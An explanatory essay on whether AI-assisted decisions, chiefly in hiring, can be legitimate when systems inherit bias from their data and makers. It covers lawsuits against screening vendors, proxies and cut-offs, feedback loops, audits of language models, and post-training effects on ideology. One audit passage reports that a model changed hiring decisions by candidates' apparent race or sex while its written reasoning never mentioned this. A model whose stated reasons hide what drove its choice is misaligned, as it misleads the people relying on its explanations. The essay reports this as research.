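# Whether AI-assisted decisions can be legitimate when the systems inherit bias from their creators and data

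## The argument from inherited bias, step by step

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which someone relies, wholly or partly, on the output of an AI system. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, lenders to judge who will repay, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). People design these systems, and the systems learn from records of what other people did. The outputs can therefore consistently favor or disfavor some group, which is called inherited bias when it comes from the designers or the records. Some people conclude that the systems are not objective and that decisions based on them are illegitimate, meaning that nobody has the right to impose them. That may be true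 of some systems, but the argument has several steps, which need different kinds of support.

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal, at least two of them as a senior product manager, through web pages run by Eightfold AI, a company that scores applicants for large employers. She got no interviews or offers, and in January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard the low scorers before anyone reads their applications. By April the case had moved to federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*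 (2026). The complaint does not include Kistler's score, because nobody showed it to her. Suppose the system gave an applicant like her 1.5, and the recruiter read only applications that scored 4 or above. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

### How a screening system learns to score people

Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching*, a post by one of the company's engineers, describes how its model works, and the outline is typical. The training data, the recorded examples from which the model learns, are tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job. Each pairing carries a label, a recorded answer such as "hired" or "not hired". Eightfold draws on records of who applied, who advanced, who got the job and who thrived in similar roles.

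The makers also need a target, the measurable quantity that the system will predict. An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but that is hard to measure, so the system largely predicts success in the hiring process instead. According to the engineer, the candidates who rank high are those likely to "engage and succeed at securing the job". Securing a job is different from doing it well, although the two may be related.

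Training means fitting a formula to the examples. The program turns each résumé and job description into numbers that measure how far the skills overlap, how close the candidate's current title is to the advertised one, and how much the past employers resemble this one. It predicts the label for each pairing, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the weights in the formula to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the weights reflect whatever patterns helped to predict who advanced. If applicants with employment gaps were rejected more often in the records, and the model has information about gaps, it will tend to give such applicants lower scores without anyone having written a rule to do so. For a new applicant, the model calculates a probability, which Eightfold scales to between 0 and 5 and rounds to half a point. The recruiter sees a ranked list.

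People act at nearly every point in this chain. Past recruiters and managers produced the labels by hiring some applicants and rejecting others. Eightfold's engineers chose the target, the model's inputs, and the ready-made language models they built it on. A recruiter writes the job description and can name "ideal candidates", often star performers on the current team, whom the system uses as reference profiles. Finally, someone at the employer decides how far down the list to read. Eightfold stresses this last choice on its page about the model, where it says that the model does not replace human judgement and that recruiters can hire anyone they like. Recruiters do have that freedom, but one who never looks below a score of 4 rejects everyone under it on the score alone.

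### Three senses of bias

Whether the score is biased depends on what the word means. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, blame much of the confusion in this debate on its different uses. They define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true rate of something in a population. Moral bias is deviation from a moral standard, such as the principle that an applicant's sex should not affect her chances. In everyday speech, bias usually means partiality, as when a referee favours the home team. Only someone with preferences can be partial, so this sense of the word applies to the makers of a system but not to the system itself.

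A model can be morally biased even if it has no statistical bias and its makers are impartial. Suppose that managers at a firm used to interview 30 of every 100 men who applied and 15 of every 100 women, although the men and women were equally qualified. Impartial engineers train a model on those records. It uses clues to sex in the résumés and gives men on average a 30% chance of an interview and women 15%. Measured against the records, the model has no statistical bias, because these averages match the managers' past interview rates. But it is morally biased, because it gives women half the chance it gives men for no reason connected with the job.

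If the engineers now alter the training data so that the model gives both groups 30%, its predictions no longer match the records. The model is statistically biased by that standard, but it is no longer morally biased against women. Danks and London describe the same approach in health care, where a developer might deliberately train a system on the distribution of care that ought to exist, so that the system does not prolong an unjust one.

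A statistical gap can be a sign of moral bias, but it does not prove that bias exists. Danks and London cite US figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, both far from women's share of the general population. Whether either gap is a moral bias depends on how it arose and on how jobs ought to be distributed, and the second question cannot be answered with employment statistics.

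A popular reply is that an algorithm is only mathematics and so cannot be biased. Stinson (2022), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, argues that we cannot assess this claim until we know what "the algorithm itself" refers to and which kind of bias is in question. If "bias" means partiality, the reply is correct. The model in the example has no preferences, but it still halves women's chances. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that developers almost always tune a model to do well on some measure of success, and that choosing the measure is a value judgement.

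### The argument

Four more terms need fixing. The first three definitions follow Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, fairly closely.

- Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of holding and using power over other people. It concerns who may decide, so a legitimate decision can still be a bad one.
- Fairness concerns how a decision-maker treats people relative to one another. It can apply to the procedure or to the way the results fall across individuals and groups.
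- Accuracy is the match between an output and the facts that it should represent. It is always accuracy about something in particular, so a model may be accurate about who got interviews and poor at telling who would do good work.
- Objectivity, as a first approximation, means that a result does not depend on the preferences of whoever produced it. The word has other senses, and inherited bias does not damage them all equally.

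With these in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The people who make AI systems are biased, and so are the records from which the systems learn.
2. The outputs of the systems carry that bias.
3. So the outputs are not objective.
4. AI-assisted decisions draw their authority from the objectivity of the outputs, or else they need an unbiased procedure in order to be legitimate.
5. So AI-assisted decisions are not legitimate.

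Steps 1 and 2 are mostly matters of fact, but calling a record morally biased assumes a moral standard. In hiring, that standard is seldom disputed. In a field experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, identical résumés drew 50% more callbacks under white-sounding names than under African American ones. Labels based on such decisions will contain the same preference.

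Step 2 does not automatically follow from step 1, because the word "bias" changes meaning between them. It usually means partiality when applied to makers, but it has to mean a departure from some standard when applied to outputs. A prejudiced engineer may build a system that treats everyone alike, and the impartial engineers in the example built one that did not. So someone has to check the system itself for bias, and two recent disputes show how unsettled the answer can be.

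In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and four other applicants allege that tools from Workday, a large maker of human-resources software, rely on biased training data or mimic earlier discriminatory hiring (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This is step 2 of the argument, made as a legal claim. Workday answers that its technology looks only at job qualifications and never at race, age or disability. But permitted information can be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected trait. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their work history, Claims Journal reported, though nobody has yet proved that it does. In November the company argued that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age-discrimination part of the suit. The hearing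 is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The other dispute concerns Eightfold's own model, Match Score. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran about 10,000 real résumé-job pairs through Match Score and nine general-purpose language models of the time, after removing names and other personal details. They counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median, and compared racial groups by the selection-rate ratio, which is the share selected from the less favoured group divided by the share selected from the more favoured one. A ratio of 1 is parity, and by a US rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Match Score's lowest ratio was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

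The four researchers all work for Eightfold, and near-equal selection rates do not exclude every kind of moral bias. Their accuracy figure also measures only how well the model matches earlier human decisions. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate at random, Match Score ranks the successful one higher about 85% of the time, but "successful" here means that an employer had already invited the person to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. Still, if the ratios are anywhere near right, systems that read the same résumés can differ widely in how much bias their outputs carry, so step 2 must be tested for each system and cannot support a verdict on all of them at once.

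Whether step 3 holds depends largely on the definition of "objective". If an objective output must not depend on anyone's preferences, then a score based on managers' past preferences isn't objective. It might qualify under a weaker definition, such as always giving the same résumé the same score.

Step 4 is a moral claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. In the first of its two versions, authority comes from objectivity. Sellers encourage this view. Eightfold, for example, says that its score gives decision makers "objective information". If step 3 holds, an employer who defends a rejection by pointing to the score's objectivity has a weak defense. But an employer's right to choose its staff probably never came from objectivity, given how many managers have hired on a hunch. As Stone and Mittelstadt point out, an air of objectivity clearly can raise perceived legitimacy, which is people's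 belief that power is rightly held, whether or not it is.

In the second version, a decision is legitimate only if the procedure behind it is unbiased. This makes step 3 unnecessary, because illegitimacy follows directly from biased outputs. It is also more persuasive, since a firm that gives women half the chance it gives equally qualified men wrongs them, even if it has the right to hire. But applied strictly, this version would condemn nearly every procedure humans have run. Stone and Mittelstadt would add that it confuses bias, a fault in how someone uses power, with legitimacy, which is about whether they should have that power at all. A decision can therefore be unfair without being illegitimate.

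The legitimacy of an unbiased system can also be questioned. Kistler and Bhaumik sued under consumer-report law, which makes credit agencies explain their scores, as Fortune (2026) noted. They complain that they could neither see nor dispute what Eightfold told employers about them, and they would have the same complaint if their scores were unbiased.

Step 5 follows if the earlier steps hold, but only for systems of which step 2 is true. The usual remedies address step 2 or step 4. Diverse development teams, which IBM recommends, and statistical correction are meant to keep bias out of the outputs. Human review, in which a person checks an output and can override it, addresses step 2 when the reviewer catches a biased score in time. It addresses step 4 if the reviewer really makes the decision, because the authority then no longer comes from the score. Rights to reasons and appeal address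 step 4 without removing the bias. If an applicant can see her score of 1.5, find out what lowered it and have a mistake corrected, she has some reason to accept the employer's decision even if the score was never objective.

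## How bias enters through the data

Training data can bias a system even when its engineers are impartial and their code has no errors. The records may include few people from some groups, or the labels may reflect prejudiced decisions. Even if someone deletes race or sex from the records, the remaining information may still reveal it. These problems often occur together, but fixing one may not reduce the others.

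### Samples that leave people out

Suppose an employer trains a model on its past applicants, 2% of whom qualified abroad and hold certificates with unfamiliar names. These applicants contribute very little to the total error that training reduces, and a model that is wrong about all of them can still be right about 98% of the records. So the model learns to score domestic certificates well and foreign ones inaccurately, and a good nurse who trained in Manila may get a low score even though no recruiter ever held her training against her.

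In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows argues that hiring tools rely on data that do not sufficiently reflect all workers, and so can shut out qualified people. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, thinks the problem is widespread. Finding out how often it occurs requires measurements for each tool.

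A group can also appear too often in the data. If the police have stopped more people with an immigrant background, their records will contain more offences by them, even if they offend no more than anyone else. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives this as an example of a biased sample. A system trained on the records will learn to associate an immigrant background with a higher likelihood of committing crimes.

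### Labels that record past prejudice

Zuiderveen Borgesius also describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s and built a program to sort them. The school trained the program on admission files from earlier years, with the selectors' decisions as labels. The program learned which characteristics were associated with admission, and it then discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so. More files from the same selectors would not have helped, because the program would have learned the same preferences more exactly.

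The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes systems that copy human judgements from systems that learn rules from outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid. Outcomes can be better labels, since a lender's opinion of a borrower does not determine whether the loan is repaid. But some supposed outcomes, such as a manager's performance rating, are themselves judgements, and the system's makers choose which outcome it learns to predict.

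Labels drawn from recruiters' behaviour also mix up exposure, preference and qualification, as Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems. A candidate who is passed over gets the same label whether she lacks the skills, the recruiter dislikes something about her, or he never scrolled down far enough to see her.

A model can match its training labels perfectly and still be biased if the labels are biased. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to an employer, and 400 in each group are qualified. Past recruiters hired nobody unqualified, but they hired 320 of the qualified applicants from group A and only 200 from group B. A model trained with these decisions as labels, and with group membership among its inputs, reproduces them exactly. It makes no errors when measured against those labels, but it rejects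 200 qualified people from group B and 80 from group A.

The selection-rate ratio measures the gap. The employer selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from B, or 20%, and 320 of 1,000 from A, or 32%, so the ratio is 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.625. That is well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. The rule is crude because it doesn't account for whether the groups are equally qualified, and it compares only selection rates. An employer that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects the second group five times as often.

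The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and on 31 July federal personnel rules dropped their references to it, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The ratio remains useful as a measurement whatever happens to the guidelines. The law also goes further than the ratio, since Burrows holds that any screening device must be judged under the Civil Rights Act by whether it measures what the job requires.

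### Proxies and cut-offs

Suppose the engineer tries to fix this by deleting group membership from the records but keeps postcodes, and one postcode is home to 90% of group B and 10% of group A. The same percentages apply to the qualified people in each group, and past recruiters did not consider the postcodes themselves.

Among qualified applicants, 360 from B and 40 from A live inside the postcode. The recruiters hired half of those from B and four-fifths of those from A, which makes 180 + 32 = 212 hires out of 400, a rate of 0.53. Another 360 qualified applicants from A and 40 from B live outside the postcode, and the recruiters hired 288 + 20 = 308 of them, a rate of 0.77. The new model's data doesn't include anyone's group, but the postcode acts as a proxy for it, because the model has learned to score qualified applicants 0.77 outside the postcode and 0.53 inside.

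The effect on group B depends heavily on how the employer uses these scores.

| Method of hiring | Hired from A | Hired from B | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past recruiters, or a perfect copy of them | 320 | 200 | 0.625 |
| Postcode model, hiring at the predicted rates | 298 | 222 | 0.74 |
| Postcode model, cut-off at 0.6 | 360 | 40 | 0.11 |
| Postcode model, top 520 scores | 372 | 148 | 0.40 |
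| Postcode model, cut-off at 0.5 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

If the employer hires 53% of the qualified applicants inside the postcode and 77% of those outside it, the bias shrinks a little. Members of B who live outside it now benefit from their neighbours' success, and members of A who live inside it lose some of their advantage.

With a cut-off at 0.6, the bias becomes far worse than the recruiters' own. The scores reflect a moderate difference in past success, 53% against 77%, but the cut-off turns it into 0% against 100%, and nine-tenths of group B live on the side with the lower score. This can happen even if nobody at the employer dislikes group B. A cut-off can enlarge an inherited bias whenever it falls between the typical scores of two groups, because it treats everyone just below it as if they had no chance.

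The bias also depends on where the cut-off is set. A cut-off at 0.5 accepts all 800 qualified applicants and the bias disappears, but few employers have that many vacancies. If the employer hires 520 people, as before, and works down from the top score, it takes all 400 qualified applicants outside the postcode and then 120 of the 400 inside, chosen at random. The ratio is then 0.40, still worse than with the recruiters. A real recruiter who reads only the applications that score 4 or more out of 5 uses a cut-off in the same way.

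Real résumés contain many possible proxies for race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Some colleges were historically Black, such as Howard, and others were mostly white, such as Georgetown. The language models they tested favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in ways other than race, but the preference shrank when they removed the models' internal signals for race. A model can therefore still respond to race after names are removed, whichever group gains.

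### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of inherited bias in hiring is Amazon's recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes how Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The team trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

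By 2015 the company had realized that the tool rated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills because so many applicants had them, but favoured candidates who used verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

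The models could do this without a field for sex because the words served as proxies. Dastin does not describe the labels in enough detail to tell how much of the bias came from past hiring decisions and how much from the shortage of women in the sample. Amazon made the programs neutral to the particular terms it had found, but its staff could not rule out that the models would sort candidates in other, equally discriminatory ways.

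The tool also recommended unqualified candidates for all sorts of jobs, and Dastin's sources said that Amazon shut it down when its results were almost random. People often leave this out and blame the project's end on sexism alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up sexist bias, but no published selection rates show how large the bias was or whether it kept anyone from getting a job.

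### Audits of language models

Many newer screening tools use general-purpose language models, which learn from vast amounts of text instead of one company's files. Researchers audit them the way field experiments test human employers, by making copies of a résumé that differ only in a name or some other sign of race or sex and comparing the responses. In 2024 University of Washington researchers found that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Most later audits have produced rather different results.

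Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on entry-level US job postings. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Human employers had favoured White names by 1.6 points in the field experiment that served as the template, which involved about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

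Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The claim that newer models reversed the old bias depends on a single old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but the finding that newer models show no preference for White names doesn't depend on that model.

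Models can show more bias in realistic tests than in simple ones. When Karvonen and Marks gave models a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, despite the same warnings. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

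Comparing candidates side by side can also bring out a bias that barely appears when they are scored separately. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the comparison with the names swapped. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%, a selection-rate ratio of 0.76, just under four-fifths. When the models rated each CV on its own, they scored women only negligibly higher. As with cut-offs, the likely reason is that a model that must choose between two nearly equal candidates can turn a very slight preference into a win or a loss.

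*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models on 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that signalled different combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in wording; for example, men were described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test that held the wording constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

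GPT-4o-mini was tested in both experiments. It favoured women in Rozado's comparisons, but as a recruiter in the tests by Keita and colleagues, it estimated that men would earn $899 more on average. Whether it is biased for or against women depends on what the employer asks it to do. Race and sex can also interact. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, Jiafu An and colleagues report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An average over all men or all Black applicants could hide that disadvantage.

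The most recent models audited this way are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had them score 572 CVs from 0 to 100, then added signs of gender, ethnicity or origin. The added signs had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks. They did have some significant effects on JEV, a cheaper system that returns scores without writing text, but the largest was 0.37 points out of 100, in favour of applicants from Africa over those from North America.

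The two GPT models were unstable. When the researchers ran unchanged CVs seven times, an average of 30% of the top five candidates dropped off Luna's shortlist in any one run, and 18% dropped off Sol's. Ul Haq and colleagues point out that this much noise could hide a small bias. *Minimal But Conditional*, another audit from 2026, notes in its abstract that studies in this literature tend to test a single condition and rarely check that their method could detect bias at all.

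Still, the preference for Black or female applicants in the audits is hard to explain if language models simply repeat the prejudices in their training text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found slight preferences for women and non-White candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage in which a model's makers shape its behaviour with ratings, written principles and examples, partly to correct biases. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. If it is right, some makers have replaced an inherited bias with one in the opposite direction, which also treats equally qualified people unequally.

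Tests that change only a name can also miss bias. The postcode model from the invented example would pass such a test because it doesn't use names, and applicants from A and B with the same postcode get the same score. Yet with the wrong cut-off, it hires nine people from A for every one from B. To find that kind of bias, an auditor has to compare selection rates among realistic applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues made that comparison and found low ratios for some general-purpose models, but an auditor can't tell from the ratios alone whether they reflect proxies, real differences in the applicants' qualifications, or both.

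### When decisions become training data

Biased decisions can also produce the data used to make later ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. Because of that attention, they record more crime there than elsewhere. A system trained on those records predicts more crime in the neighbourhood, so the police send more patrols and record even more crime there.

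In the hiring example, one round can do lasting damage. Suppose the employer uses the 0.6 cut-off, and another 1,000 applicants of the same kind apply from each group. In the new records, every qualified person outside the postcode got a job and nobody inside it did. A model retrained on them scores qualified applicants 1 outside the postcode and 0 inside. With the old scores, the employer could have hired every qualified applicant by lowering the cut-off to 0.5. After retraining, no cut-off can separate the qualified people inside the postcode from the unqualified people there.

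The retrained model scores better than the old one on the usual measure, which is how often a model's decisions match its labels. With the cut-off at 0.6, the old model disagreed with the recruiters' decisions in 304 of 2,000 cases, rejecting 212 people they had hired and accepting 92 they had not. The retrained model matches all of its labels because those labels are the old model's decisions.

Real feedback loops are rarely this simple, since recruiters sometimes overrule a ranking and vendors may combine records from many employers. But the exposure problem that Zhao and Wei describe makes such loops likely. If a recruiter never opens an application that scored 1.5, the records show only that the applicant did not advance. A vendor that trains its next model on those records will count the low score as a correct prediction, even if the applicant would have been excellent.

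Labels based on outcomes reduce this problem but do not remove it. An employer can discover that it scored someone too high, because it sees how the people it hired perform. But it does not see how the people it rejected would have performed, so its mistakes about them never appear in the data. To find those mistakes, it has to collect evidence about people the system would reject, for instance by interviewing a random sample of low scorers.

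## How bias enters through the makers' choices

If an employer had records that represented every group well and every label was correct, its engineers would still have to decide what the system should predict, what information to give it and where to set the cut-off. The makers of a language model also choose whose ratings and which written principles to train it on. Any of these choices can disadvantage a group, even if nobody intends it.

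### What to predict

The best-known example is a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in a 2019 paper in *Science*. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers had the program predict health costs instead. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

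The program scored patients by their predicted costs, which were a poor guide to need. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care. As a result, Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the program enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally ill patients had been equally likely to get a place. Better cost records would not have helped, because the program was already predicting costs correctly.

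In the usual account, the health system wanted to help the sickest patients but used a poor proxy for sickness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system may simply have wanted to save money, in which case costs were a good target for a bad goal. Engineers can fix a poor proxy by choosing a better one, but an organisation that only wants savings has no reason to adopt it. The developer seems to have made an honest mistake, since it worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health and reduced the bias by 84%, but this is little evidence of what the program's buyers wanted.

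Arrests are a poor measure of crime because they partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. The same chapter explains that even a complete record of crimes might be the wrong target, because predicting where crime will happen is different from knowing where a patrol would prevent it.

A hiring system can rank the same applicants differently depending on what the employer has it predict, even if the data are accurate. A system that predicts who will still be on staff in three years will mark down groups whose members more often leave to care for relatives, while one that predicts monthly sales during employment may not. The employer has to decide which outcome it cares about, because it can't learn that from the data.

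An explicit target at least lets people see the choice and dispute it. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. If the authorities had been required to name a target for a model, they would have found it much harder to leave their intentions unclear.

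### What to leave out and where to draw the line

Makers also decide which facts a system can take into account. The chapter describes software used to decide whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The entry was correct, but the form had no place to record the amputation, which was the relevant fact.

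Leaving information out also lumps different people together. If an insurer looks only at the model and colour of a car, a very skilled driver with a red sports car pays for the accidents of other drivers of red sports cars. The insurer could ask for more information, but some of it might be a proxy for a protected trait.

Choosing the cut-off score for an interview also involves a value judgement. Suppose a score gives the true probability *p* that an applicant would do the job well. The employer can make two mistakes: interviewing someone unsuitable or rejecting someone good. If it regards a wrongful rejection as *r* times as bad as a wasted interview, it should interview when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to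 0.2, and an applicant with a score of 0.3 gets an interview.

Records of past applicants can't settle how much weight to give wrongful rejections relative to wasted interviews. Employers and applicants will probably disagree about it, since wasted interviews cost the employer money and wrongful rejections harm the applicant. Few employers work out this weighting, but anyone who sets a cut-off has implicitly chosen one.

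### Whose ratings and which principles

Building a language model involves further choices. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. The developers show it examples of good answers, and they usually have people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A program then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the kind of answer the raters preferred. Developers may also write principles and have a model grade answers against them.

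The raters can be few, and they don't always agree, so a different group would train a somewhat different model. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues.

Raters and developers are more likely to notice some prejudices than others. In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Peters (2022) argues that democratic societies have strong norms against racial and gender bias but weaker ones against political bias, so political bias more easily gets into a system and stays there. He cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship. Most picked the student who shared their politics, even when the other had higher grades. If people like these labelled job applications to train a hiring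 system, the system could learn the same preference from signs of politics in a CV, such as campaign work.

Written principles also leave much to interpretation. "Be fair to every applicant" could mean ignoring sex, or giving some help to women in a field that has long excluded them. When two applicants are nearly equal, who is chosen can depend on which reading is used.

Language models also show consistent preferences about working life. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to agree or disagree with opposing claims on six workplace topics, in 12 languages. All ten favoured female managers, older workers, remote work and a four-day week. Guey and colleagues call a preference a bias only where an outside standard exists, such as equal-employment law on sex and age, so they count the preference for female managers as a bias but not the one for a four-day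 week. They did not test base models, so we cannot tell from their results whether these preferences came from the raters, the principles or the original training text.

### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026). The study covered 3,991 political figures and whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported.

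The researchers first asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, in a prompt that didn't mention politics or opinions. They then put the answer into a new conversation with the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Asking for a description is closer to how people use these models than giving them a political questionnaire. One weakness is that each model grades its own description, so a model that rates its own praise as neutral would appear more neutral than it is.

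The answers varied with the language of the prompt. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Russian they tended to favour critics of the West, and in Chinese, supporters of China. The answers also varied with the region where the model was built. Western models rated figures associated with minority rights and equality relatively highly, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low.

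The differences were largest when language and region changed together. US models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more positively than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more positively. Models from the same country also differed: in English, Google's Gemini described figures with progressive social values more favourably, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, did so for those who stressed national sovereignty.

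These findings show that models differ by region. Buyl and colleagues did not measure what any creator believed, and they write that they did not aim to identify the causes of the differences. The paper's title goes further by saying that models reflect their creators. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a news report on the study, likewise says that models tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them.

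Regional training data could be one cause. A Chinese company may train on more Chinese text, and its model may carry the attitudes in that text into its English answers. Buyl and colleagues reply, in effect, that makers choose the text as part of the model's design. That's true, but a company may choose Chinese text because its customers speak Chinese, whatever its engineers think of Hong Kong. It may also tune a model to please a government or a market. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's model is more supportive of China than Alibaba's because Baidu sells mainly at home and Alibaba has international ambitions. The gap between Gemini and Grok is harder to attribute to regional data, since their makers can draw on the same English-language web. The gap suggests that the companies made different choices, though not necessarily that their staff hold different beliefs.

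A more direct test compares a base model with the post-trained version from the same company. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, so that a model would not look biased merely because it rated aggressors as less justified or picked the first answer.

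In six of the seven pairs, post-training shifted the model's attitude to China in the direction one would expect from where its maker is based. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base model was close to neutral, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The post-trained version even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to another invented country called Bretherland.

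These results are suggestive, but the sample is small. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the same direction about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and when it had to explain its reasoning first, the odds fell to about 2.3 to 1. A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question does not bring out. Even if post-training did create the preference for China, Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba intended it or it was a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

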